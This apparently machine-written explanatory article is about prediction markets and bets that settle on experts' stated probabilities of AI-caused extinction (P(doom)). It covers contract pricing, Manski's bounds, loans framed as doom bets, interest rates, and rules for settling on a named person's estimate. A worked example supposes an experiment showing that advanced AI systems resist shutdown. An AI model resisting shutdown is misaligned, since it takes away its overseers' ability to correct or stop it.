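# Prediction markets on experts' estimates of existential risk

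## How a prediction market produces a probability

A prediction market trades contracts whose payoff depends on a future fact, so people can read the price as a forecast. The University of Iowa opened an early one on the 1988 US presidential election, and traders now use similar markets to bet on football games and interest rates. Human extinction is a poor subject for such a market because nobody would be left to collect. "Only a fool would bet on human extinction", the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in a footnote to his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Some forecasters therefore bet on the probability of catastrophe that a named expert, or a group of experts, will later state. For AI catastrophes, people in the field call that probability a P(doom). A market on an estimate settles (that is, decides what its contracts pay) based on what the expert says, rather than on whether the catastrophe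 happens, as a direct market would.

### Contracts and prices

The simplest contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose it trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance of happening expects an average payout of 40 cents, so buying the contract brings an expected gain of 10 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 20% expects to gain 10 cents by selling, since the average payout would be only 20 cents. In general, a trader who believes the probability is q and faces a price p expects to gain q − p by buying and p − q by selling. A risk-neutral trader, who considers only the expected gain and not how widely the result may vary, buys at any price below q and sells at any price above it.

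The price rises as people buy and falls as they sell, until the two sides balance. Anyone who knows something the price does not yet reflect can profit by trading on it, and that trade moves the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, therefore treat the price of a yes/no contract as a probability, provided traders are risk-neutral. They think this is a fair assumption when people stake small sums. In their example from 2003, the betting exchange TradeSports listed a contract that would pay $100 if John Poindexter, a Pentagon official caught in a political row, was out of his post by the end of August. Early trades implied a chance of about 40%. On 31 July, within minutes of the first reports that insiders expected a resignation, the price jumped to around $80. It fell back toward $50 as August went on with no date announced, then closed at $96 on the day Poindexter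 issued a resignation letter.

The assumption fails when a dollar is worth more to traders in one outcome than in the other, and a global catastrophe is close to the worst case of this.

One can also compare prices with past outcomes to check whether they are accurate probabilities. If they are, contracts trading at 62 cents should pay out about 62% of the time. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found that calibration varies a good deal with the subject and the time left before settlement. On the exchange Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before settlement had about an 83% chance of paying out.

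### What the price reveals about the traders

It is tempting to take the price as the average opinion of the people trading. The economist Charles Manski showed that it need not be. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, imagines a large crowd of risk-neutral traders who disagree, each with a fixed budget and each too small to move the price alone. Each of them puts the whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. At a price B, a dollar buys 1/B "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − B) "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so if a share s of the money goes to "yes", the market balances only when s/B = (1 − s)/(1 − B), which means s = B. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, then

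B = P(q > B),

or in words, the price equals the fraction of traders whose belief lies above the price.

At a price of 20 cents, then, a fifth of the traders think the event more than 20% likely and the rest think it less likely, but the price does not show how much more or less. The average belief is lowest if the doubters are all near zero and the believers just above 20%, which gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. It is highest if the doubters are just below 20% and the believers are certain, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 36%. Manski's general result is that, at a price of B dollars, the average lies between B² and 2B − B². This interval is widest at a price of 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%, and it narrows toward either end, so Manski calls prices near zero or one very informative about average beliefs. That is right in percentage points, but the ratio between the two bounds grows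 as the price falls. A price of 5 cents is compatible with an average belief of 0.25% or of nearly 10%, a 39-fold difference that would matter a lot for a risk of extinction.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that the result depends on traders betting everything they have on the slightest disagreement with the price, whereas real people hold something back. Their model instead gives traders logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling their wealth is always worth the same to them however rich they are. At price B, a trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q then buys y(q − B)/(B(1 − B)) contracts, an amount proportional to the gap between belief and price. These demands sum to zero when the price exactly equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Other plausible attitudes to risk give a price close to the average,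 typically within a percentage point when beliefs span a range of about ten points. The difference grows as beliefs spread out, and it is largest for probabilities near zero and one.

When Manski's first draft circulated, Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) gave a blunter answer, asking who had ever said that the price was the average belief. On this view, a price only needs to predict the event, and Manski had offered no better way of combining what people know. That seems a good reply for elections, because prices can be checked against many past results. A direct market on extinction will never build up such a record, but a market on experts' estimates can, because the experts later state their numbers.

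### Contracts that pay a fraction

Some contracts, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz call index contracts, pay in proportion to a number. The Iowa market of 1988 paid 2½ cents for each percentage point of the vote that a candidate won. An index contract on an expert's estimate pays 0.20 if the expert says 20%, so someone who bought at 0.15 gains 0.05 and someone who bought at 0.25 loses 0.05. The price stands for the average value that traders expect the number to take. Manski's argument also applies to index contracts, and the only change to the derivation is that each trader's expected payout replaces q.

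Websites often display both kinds of price as a percentage, which can be confusing. In February 2026, the market *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* on the play-money site Manifold showed "19% chance". This was a forecast of a survey average, not the probability of an event. The forecast was easy by then because the market's creator had surveyed 21 people at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, found a mean of 18.7% (the median was 10%), and announced that the market would settle on that mean unless another survey turned up.

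A yes/no contract on an estimate needs a threshold. One of the Manifold markets in the LessWrong post *AI doom markets*, by Ihor Kendiukhov, is on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year of the claim. Its price is the probability that he will make such a claim. A site can also divide the range from 0 to 100% into bins and offer a yes/no contract on each. This gives more information than an index contract, which gives only an average. An average of 20% could mean that traders are nearly certain the expert will say 20%, or that they consider 5% and 35% equally likely.

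The choice between an index contract and a yes/no contract also affects how much traders can win. On Manifold's *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI*, a commenter pointed out that if the realistic range is 5% to 35%, traders can make little relative to the money they must tie up. An index contract bought at 0.20 could then earn at most 0.15, while a yes/no contract bought at the same price could earn 0.80.

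### Where people trade

Kalshi and Polymarket take real money. Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, matches buyers with sellers at prices from 1 to 99 cents. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people around the world trade under pseudonyms. Both were large by the end of 2025. Le counts 64.7 million trades on Kalshi since 2021, two thirds of them on sports, and 288.7 million on Polymarket since 2023. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on these markets, complains that questions get neglected if they resolve far in the future, depend on conditions or are hard to settle, while sports betting booms. Questions about expert estimates of extinction risk can have all three drawbacks.

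Metaculus has no trading. Its members enter probabilities or dates, the site combines them into a community forecast, and it scores each member once the answer is known. People can also bet on these forecasts in prediction markets. On 24 December 2025, the Metaculus estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) was May 2033. A Manifold market on the events of 2026 included a contract on whether that date would move to before 2030. Another contract in the same market pays according to its creator's own P(doom) at the end of the year.

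Most such questions appear on Manifold, because any user can write one there. Its currency, mana, is play money, so traders play mostly for the satisfaction of being right. Manifold's *P(Doom)* market on Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, settles on the next P(doom) that he states in public. On 13 September 2025 it showed an expected answer of 40%, from ten traders, compared with the 20% that Bengio had given in July 2023. In April 2025 Manifold was also advertising sweepstakes markets with cash prizes, but by September the Bengio page offered newcomers only mana.

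### Existential risk and P(doom)

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which covers outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone would be a poor definition, since humanity will die out eventually even if all goes well, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. The catastrophe is dying out early, so Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* uses the term "premature extinction".

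P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, has no standard definition. Some people who quote one mean literal extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The time span also varies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, caused an uproar in September 2026 by putting the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many other quoted figures have no date attached.

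A contract's payout can depend heavily on how it words "doom". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, has given different probabilities for different outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists several, including 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in that time. An index contract on "Christiano's P(doom)" could therefore pay 0.20 or 0.46, depending on which outcome it counted as doom. Some market creators use more unusual definitions. In Manifold's *What's My P(doom) in 2025?*, a market on its creator's own estimate, a superintelligence that kills everyone and then fills the universe with happiness counts as "not doom", which baffled at least one commenter.

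### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A market on an expert's estimate pays only on the figure the expert gives later, which may differ from both the expert's current figure and the actual chance of catastrophe. In the Bengio market, for example, a trader who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, but expects Bengio to say 45% next time, should still bet on a high answer. The 40% on the page was therefore a guess about Bengio's next public figure, not his current opinion or ten people's own estimate of the risk. The guess was made more than two years after the last figure the page cites, and traders may have thought he had grown more worried or would frame the question differently.

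It would be stranger for Bengio himself to expect his estimate to rise from 20% to 40%. Someone with consistent beliefs cannot expect their own estimate to rise, because a good reason to think it will be 40% next year is already a reason to raise it now. They can still expect it to change. An expert at 20% who is waiting for a test result might think they are equally likely to end up at 36% or 4%, which average to 20%. Traders can expect the expert's estimate to rise, because they may know things the expert does not or disagree about what the evidence will show.

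Betting on statements probably also reduces Manski's problem. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the probability of the catastrophe itself at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. When beliefs differ that much, the market price may be far from the average belief. Traders should disagree less about what Bengio will say next, because they can all look up what he said last time.

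Even if traders forecast an expert's estimate to the percentage point, the estimate could still be wrong. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI and has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

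## Choosing what to bet on

People have bet on extinction itself, and have also made bets that pay the pessimist in advance. Both seem more direct than betting on what an expert will say, but the terms the two sides agree on reveal little about the risk. Calculating what each side should be willing to pay shows why.

### Extinction itself

The price of a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2040 would fall toward zero whether the true risk is 1% or 90%. If humanity survives, this "yes" contract pays nothing, and if humanity dies out, nobody is left to pay, collect or spend the dollar. A trader who only wants money should therefore refuse to buy "yes" at any price, even if they are as sure of doom as Yampolskiy. A "no" contract pays $1 in every future where a dollar is useful. Optimists and pessimists should find it equally attractive compared with a savings account, which would also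 be useless after extinction, so everyone would rather sell "yes" than buy it.

Actual prices can stay above zero for reasons mostly unrelated to the risk. On Manifold, this can make the price closer to an opinion poll than a forecast. Some people buy "yes" to express an opinion, since they are only spending play money (mana). Traders who could push the price down have better uses for their mana than waiting until 2040 for a small gain.

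The problem is milder for disasters that leave survivors, but it remains. An Australian might expect their own government to outlast a nuclear war, and so value winnings after the war more than an American would. The contract would still pay in US dollars, which might be worthless by then. Its price would depend on who expects to survive and what they expect money to be worth, as well as on the chance of war.

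Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, suggested trading tickets to a survival shelter, which people would want during the catastrophe. The more people worried, the more they would pay for a ticket. Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that this works only if shelters help, ticket holders have time to reach them, and whoever controls the entrance still honours tickets. An AI takeover might meet none of these conditions.

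Traders could also bet on smaller disasters, such as AI killing a thousand or a million people, and forecasters could use the prices to extrapolate to extinction. Survivors could settle these contracts normally. The extrapolation assumes that AI disasters come in a fairly smooth range of sizes, as epidemics do. Some of the people most worried about extinction expect a jump from a few deaths to extinction, and the prices of the smaller contracts could not show whether these people are right.

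### Events that change the odds of survival

Extinction risk can also distort the price of a contract that never mentions extinction. Let E be some event, such as a treaty limiting AI development, and let X be extinction before the contract settles. A trader buys "yes" on E at price p. Assume for now that the trader neither gains nor loses anything if X happens, since money no longer matters. If X does not happen, the trader gains 1 − p if there is a treaty and loses p if there is not. The expected gain is

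(1 − P(X)) × (P(E | not X) − p),

where P(E | not X) is the probability of the treaty given that humanity survives. The trader breaks even when p equals that probability, which Bayes' theorem lets us rewrite:

p = P(E | not X) = P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X)).

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% overall but only 5% if there is a treaty. The price is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, times the treaty's true probability, so a contract on a treaty with a 60% chance would sell for 63.3 cents. If an event E makes extinction more likely, its contract sells for less than the true probability. For example, if the risk given E were 40%, the price would be two thirds of the true probability. When E is extinction itself, P(X | E) is 1 and the formula gives a price of zero, as in the direct market.

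The questionable assumption here is that extinction costs the trader nothing. Traders pay when they buy, and they could have spent that money on a holiday. For someone who would have done so, the stake is a loss in every future. The chance that there is a treaty *and* humanity survives is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%, so "yes" is worth only 57 cents to them. The chance that there is no treaty and humanity survives is 33%, so by the same reasoning someone on the other side will pay at most 33 cents for "no", which amounts to selling "yes" for at least 67 cents. Neither of them wants to trade between 57 and 67 cents. The gap is ten cents because the risk of extinction is 10%.

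A trader can get around this by borrowing the stake and repaying the loan after settlement. They can still go on the holiday, and they repay only if humanity survives. Gains and losses then both occur only in futures with survivors, so the break-even price returns to 63.3 cents, apart from the interest on the loan. The same holds for a trader who would otherwise have saved the money, because extinction would make the savings worthless too. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) derives a general version of this result. If investors place no value on payouts after extinction, the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still matters. If traders are also risk-neutral, dividing the price of the treaty contract by the price of a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date therefore gives P(E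 | not X).

For now the distortion is probably small, because only extinction before settlement counts and many contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi settle within a year. Suppose the extinction risk for the coming year is 3%, but would drop to 0.2% if China invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. An invasion contract that would otherwise sell for 9 cents would sell for 9.26. Even with these generous numbers, the effect is far too small to distinguish from ordinary price noise. A treaty that lowers the risk only in the 2030s would not distort the price of a contract that settles in 2028.

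We also can't run the formula backward to recover the risk of extinction, because that would require P(E) and P(X | E), and the market supplies only one number. Some people who fear AI have proposed betting that governments will pass a moratorium on data centres, because they expect to be alive to spend the winnings only if something like that happens. This may be a sensible bet for them, but it would make the price a worse forecast of the moratorium, and the price still wouldn't be a usable forecast of extinction.

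### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Because Caplan paid upfront, Yudkowsky can benefit from being right by spending the money before the world ends. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, or if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

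Two later bets used the same two-for-one terms. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement, gave 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. In return Greg Colbourn, a PauseAI supporter, owes 20,000 euros plus inflation if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500 plus inflation on 1 January 2030.

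It is tempting to conclude that anyone who takes such a bet thinks doom is at least 50% likely. That ignores the value of having the money early. Let r be the yearly return, after inflation, that would persuade the pessimist to put off spending if there were no risk of extinction. An amount A received today is then worth A(1 + r)^T in T years. If the pessimist must repay B in the futures where humanity survives, and puts the chance of extinction by then at x, the bet breaks even when A(1 + r)^T = (1 − x)B, or

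x = 1 − (A/B)(1 + r)^T.

In all three bets B is twice A, which gives these break-even probabilities:

| Yearly return after inflation | Caplan and Yudkowsky (13 years) | Grilo and Colbourn (3.67 years) | Caplan and Colbourn (4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 39% |
| 10% | below 0% | 29% | 27% |

The last column rounds up a term of slightly under four years. For comparison, ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.92% after inflation on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The terms of the 2017 bet would suit someone who needs a 5% return and sees only a 6% chance of doom, or someone who needs a 10% return and sees no danger.

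These figures only show whether the bet beats doing nothing, but the pessimist could also borrow from a bank. When Caplan (2017) first announced the bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* works through a similar case, in which receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end. By the same arithmetic, Yudkowsky is borrowing at about 5.5% above inflation and Colbourn, in his bet with Caplan, at 19% or more. A pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate elsewhere should do that, however certain they are of doom, because extinction would cancel either debt.

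The optimist's view of the risk also doesn't affect whether the bet is worthwhile. Extinction would also make bonds worthless, which Caplan could have bought instead, so he only has to compare what the bet and the bonds pay if humanity survives. He describes the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

Colbourn's case shows how many other considerations can go into such a deal. He thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom, so he put the chance of extinction by the start of 2028 at roughly even. Grilo put the risk at one in ten million per year. Although their beliefs differed by a factor of more than a million, they settled on the two-for-one terms that Caplan and Yudkowsky had used. Colbourn has no steady income, so banks would not lend to him, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about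 10%. That was much cheaper than the 21% a year implied by the bet, although the lender could have sold his collateral if prices fell. He said he wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said about AI, and he thought PauseAI could do more good with the money in 2024 than with twice as much later.

Yudkowsky commented under Caplan's announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, one on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and one on the 2016 election, while Caplan kept winning his. Half in jest, Yudkowsky hoped that Caplan's winning streak would help prevent the end of the world.

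### Will the pessimist pay?

Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save money to repay a bet. Caplan therefore has to worry about default, especially if the pessimist he bets against is sincere. Grilo calculated how much of this risk he could accept. He would otherwise have put his money into a stock fund that he expected to return 5% a year after inflation, or 20% over the term of the bet. Since Colbourn owed him double his stake, Grilo needed at least a 60% chance of full repayment (1.20/2) to match that return. He thought he would get about 90% of the benefit.

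The possibility of default makes the bet even harder to interpret. If the pessimist repays with probability d when humanity survives, the break-even risk of extinction becomes 1 − (A/B)(1 + r)^T/d. With no interest and a 20% chance of default, the pessimist breaks even at 37.5% instead of 50%. An outsider would need to know how trustworthy Colbourn is before inferring anything about his beliefs, and Colbourn himself may not know whether he will be able to pay.

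Lenders usually deal with this by demanding collateral, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the end than they started with. A house would work better because the owner can keep living in it. Colbourn was willing to offer property as collateral, but had heard that a court would probably not enforce the contract.

As Fox notes, a bet on extinction before 2040 is, for each bettor, a bet on extinction *or* their own death before 2040. An old person who does not care about their heirs could take the money without having any opinion about AI. Caplan and Yudkowsky tried to deal with this by making the debt pass to Yudkowsky's main heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

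A commenter on Caplan's post described a cleverer contract. They paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and he will owe them $1,000 plus inflation if someone builds a superintelligence with goals unlike ours and the world survives. The winner would be alive to collect, and Yudkowsky's side of the bet depends on a claim he actually makes, that such an AI would destroy us. However, if no one builds a superintelligence, he keeps the $10 even though his claim was never tested.

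### Interest rates as a bet on doom

If a loan is a bet on doom, the bond market might already contain a forecast. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post in January 2023. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. People who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save, since an extra dollar will mean little to them later. In both cases borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation captures this:

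r ≈ ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly risk of extinction, g the expected growth in consumption, and γ a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When the post appeared, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. The three economists concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) later found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation expectations covering 89. This gives some reason to trust the formula for ordinary changes in growth, but it cannot show how investors would price extinction. The formula also adds the effects of growth and extinction risk together. If γ is 2, a rise of one percentage point in rates could mean an extra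 1% chance of extinction every year or half a point of extra growth, so interest rates could at best indicate that something drastic was coming.

Andrews and Farboodi found that, oddly, long-term US government bond yields fell around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The fall exceeded a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. To explain this in the simplest model, the average release would have had to lower either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. It is hard to see why a better AI model would make extinction look less likely. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, such as AI shifting wealth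 toward rich households that save more. They also cite *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

Whether AI-driven growth would raise or lower interest rates is also uncertain. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In that model, yields change little at any maturity, so they would be a poor way to detect what investors believe about AI.

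A more basic difficulty is that investors who foresee extinction cannot get rich from it. An investor who foresees an oil shortage can buy oil and enjoy the profit, but one who foresees extinction can only borrow and spend, and one person's spending will not move the bond market. So the usual reason for trusting prices, that a well-informed minority will correct them for profit, hardly applies. Ordinary news also moves yields, which can obscure any effect of extinction risk. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November 2026 to 2.92% ten days later. Taken literally, with everything else in the formula unchanged, that would mean the yearly risk of extinction had risen by 0.29 percentage points.

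### What the expert will say later

Fox suggests forecasting the odds that people will accept once the event is near and they know more about it. This would not work if the later bettors traded contracts on extinction itself. Those contracts would be worthless in a catastrophe, so their price would be close to zero, and so would today's forecast of that price. An expert's stated probability avoids this problem because the expert does not have to buy a contract.

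The price of a contract on that statement equals the probability of catastrophe under one condition. Let Q be the probability of catastrophe that the expert will state at time T, and let an index contract pay Q dollars. Ignoring the delay before it pays, risk-neutral traders who agree with one another will price it at E[Q], the average of the figures they think the expert might give, weighted by how likely each one is. Now suppose that Q will be exactly what the traders themselves would believe if they learned everything the expert will know at T, on top of what they know already. Since people with consistent beliefs cannot expect their own estimates to drift up or down (the law of iterated expectations), it follows that

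E[Q] = P(X),

where P(X) is the traders' current probability of catastrophe.

For example, traders might think a planned experiment has a 25% chance of showing that advanced AI systems resist shutdown. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 56% if it did and 8% if it did not, so their current estimate is 0.25 × 56% + 0.75 × 8% = 20%. If they expect the expert to react as they would, the contract trades at 20 cents. If they expect the expert to overreact to a bad result and say 72%, it trades at 24 cents, although their own estimate is still 20%.

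The expert does not have to be right every time, or even to know everything the traders know. It is enough that the traders cannot predict which way the expert will be wrong on average. More generally, the price equals the traders' probability plus the bias they expect:

E[Q] = P(X) + (E[Q] − P(X)).

The equation is trivially true, but the term in brackets is a problem because traders make money by predicting the expert's bias, as in the Bengio market, and gain nothing by correcting it.

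Stubbornness is a related problem. If an expert will say 10% whatever happens, the contract will trade at 10 cents and reflect nothing the traders know about AI. Their knowledge affects the price only if they expect the expert to learn the same things, or at least to see evidence that points the same way. The market therefore needs an expert who changes their mind for good reasons, which is harder to establish than fame or seniority. Researchers have run experiments on how well people can predict such changes of mind.

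The expert and the traders also have to interpret the question the same way. A contract might settle on the expert's estimate of the chance of extinction "within ten years". If the expert answers in 2031, the estimate covers the years to 2041, while a trader in 2026 may be thinking of the years to 2036. A fixed end date, such as 2100, avoids this mismatch.

### Catastrophe before the expert answers

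A contract on an estimate still has to survive until settlement. If extinction comes before T, the expert never gives a figure and the traders never get paid. As with the treaty, the price then reflects only the futures where humanity lasts that long. Someone who wants the total probability of catastrophe has to add back the part that comes earlier:

P(X) = P(X before T) + P(no X before T) × E[Q | no X before T].

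Here Q is the expert's probability, stated at T, that catastrophe will still happen before the fixed end date. If the chance of catastrophe before T is 5%, the contract trades at 20 cents, and traders expect no bias in the expert's estimate, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 24%. Treating the price as the total risk would understate it by four percentage points.

This also changes what a consistent expert should expect to say later. An expert might now put the total risk at 24%, including a 5% chance of catastrophe before T. If no catastrophe has happened by T, they can expect to say 20%, because humanity will have got through the early danger. The two estimates are consistent because the expert's average later belief is still 24% when the 5% of futures where catastrophe has already happened are counted as 100%.

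A market cannot supply the 5%, because a contract on catastrophe before T has the same flaw as any other direct market. Whoever reads the price must add their own guess. The guess matters less if the contract settles soon. If the 5% were spread evenly over five years, a contract that settled after one year would leave out only about 1% and would trade at about 23 cents, less than one point below the total of 24%. But the expert would have only a year to learn anything, so the price might be little more than a forecast that they will repeat their last estimate.

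## Writing a question that settles on a named person's estimate

A market on an expert's estimate can settle only if the expert states a number and the traders agree that it counts. Manifold's markets on Bengio and on Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch and briefly OpenAI's chief executive, have nearly identical rules. Each settles on the next P(doom) its subject states in public. In April 2025, the Shear market had seven traders and an expected answer of 37%. Shear had never given a figure of his own, though he said in June 2023 that the probability could be as high as 50%.

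### Whose estimate, of what, and by when

A named person can have more than one estimate. In 2024 Hinton said he personally puts the existential threat above 50%, but that 10% to 20% is more plausible once he takes into account the opinions of everyone he knows. A market on "Hinton's P(doom)" could settle on either figure, so its creator should say which counts.

The Bengio and Shear markets leave the definition of doom to the person answering. This lets more statements count, but traders have to guess how the next interviewer will frame the question. When Bengio gave his 20% in 2023, he put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50%. If all of the risk came from cases where such AI arrives within the decade, he could have held the same beliefs and answered 40% to an interviewer who asked him to assume that it would.

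A creator who supplies a definition should do so before anyone trades. Joern, the creator of Manifold's *What's My P(doom) in 2025?*, first defined doom as human extinction. In January 2024 Joern changed the definition to exclude some futures without humans or with humans in alien hands. Joern later reported growing more confident that humanity would lose control of AI, but said the P(doom) for the market had gone down, partly because a superintelligence might sell humanity to benevolent aliens. Traders who had correctly bet on Joern becoming more worried were therefore still wrong about the payout.

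Neither the Bengio nor the Shear market sets a deadline for the statement. Both pages list 2 December as the closing date, but on Manifold closing only stops trading. The creator can reopen and extend the market, so traders could wait years for their stakes.

### What counts as a number

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. That was a good reason to expect his next estimate to be lower, but it could not settle the market, because only a numerical estimate counts.

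Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a formula instead of a number. It combines four probabilities:

P<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

Bengio suggests averaging the result over values from a poll of experts. A reader who put all four probabilities at 50% would get about 19%, but that would be the reader's estimate, not Bengio's. The question's writer should specify that only a total the expert states will count.

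The question should also specify who interprets the person's statement. The Bengio market uses the 20% he stated outright in his 2023 interview. In June 2025, Wikipedia's list of P(doom) values gave him 50% from the same interview, apparently because someone used an input to his estimate as the estimate itself. The list also put Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, above 50%, based on an old remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. A market's creator can decide in advance how to convert words into numbers, as in Manifold's *What will be the P(doom) of these individuals*, where "a tossup" means 50%, but two people who use that phrase may still have different numbers in mind.

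Ranges are a more common problem. Of the 33 people on that list, eight had a range and nine had only a bound, such as "more than 80%". Under the Bengio and Shear rules, a range of 15 percentage points or less settles at its midpoint and a wider one does not count. The 10% to 25% listed for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would just qualify and settle at 17.5%. The 10% to 30% listed for Elon Musk and the 5% to 50% listed for Shear are too wide. Four of the eight ranges would settle a market.

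The rules do not cover one-sided bounds, such as Yudkowsky's "more than 95%". If that counts as a range from 95% to 100%, it would settle at 97.5%, while "more than 50%" would be too wide to count. Vague statements would then settle the market for people near certainty but not for people in the middle. The midpoint is also debatable for low estimates. A range of 1% to 15% settles at 8%, although the geometric mean, which is the middle in terms of multiples, is about 4%.

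The price is a forecast of the expert's next *narrow* estimate. If the expert gives wide ranges when unsure and a precise number when alarmed, the price will be higher than their average opinion.

### If no number ever comes

If Bengio dies without giving another figure, his market settles at his old 20%. Shear's becomes void, and traders get their stakes back. Suppose traders think there is a probability s that the expert will give a number that counts, and expect it to average m if so. The expected answer in the Bengio market is then

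s × m + (1 − s) × 20%.

The fallback pulls the price toward 20%, and Manifold's page shows only the combined figure, which was 40% in September 2025. That price would mean traders expected about 42% from Bengio if they were 90% sure he would answer, and about 49% if they were 70% sure.

In Shear's market the expected answer is m, since no one gains or loses if he stays silent. This is easier to read, but it still leaves out what he would have said in the futures where he stays silent. Suppose Shear is equally likely to end up at 10% or at 50%, and has a 20% chance of stating the figure publicly in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. His estimate averages 30%, but the market would trade at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%, because his estimate is 50% in most of the futures where he answers.

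Voiding a market can also mean that traders wait years to get back exactly what they put in. Those who sold at a profit before the end lose that profit, which can leave them with a negative balance. According to Manifold's FAQ as of April 2026, only moderators and staff can void a market, and creators should not write questions that rely on voiding. The creator of the Shear market may therefore be unable to void it as promised.

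A creator could instead settle the question at the last market price, but this is easy to exploit. Each purchase raises the price, so someone who buys heavily just before the end pays less on average than the final price and profits from the difference.

The bigger omission is that the rules don't cover an expert who gets tired of the question. Both fallbacks apply only when the expert dies, which is less likely over a few years.

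### Fractional payoffs, bins and ladders

The creator also has to choose how the number turns into a payout. An older guide from Manifold explains that its index contracts, which it calls numeric markets, work like yes/no markets stretched over a range, with "no" at the bottom and "yes" at the top. If the range runs from L to U and the expert says Q, a "yes" share pays

(Q − L)/(U − L).

On a range from 0 to 100%, the difference between an answer of 5% and one of 35% is worth 0.30 per share. On a range from 0 to 50%, it is worth 0.60, which gives people more reason to trade. The guide recommends a narrow range for such questions, with any answer above the maximum settling at the maximum. An answer of 80% would then pay the same as one of 50%, so the price would understate the average answer if traders thought answers above 50% were plausible.

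The Bengio and Shear markets use bins, only one of which pays out, and the "expected" figure on each page summarises them. Question writers need to set the bin edges carefully. One commenter on Manifold's market on the median estimate of machine-learning researchers proposed bins of 0–10%, 11–20% and so on, which leave no place for 10.5%.

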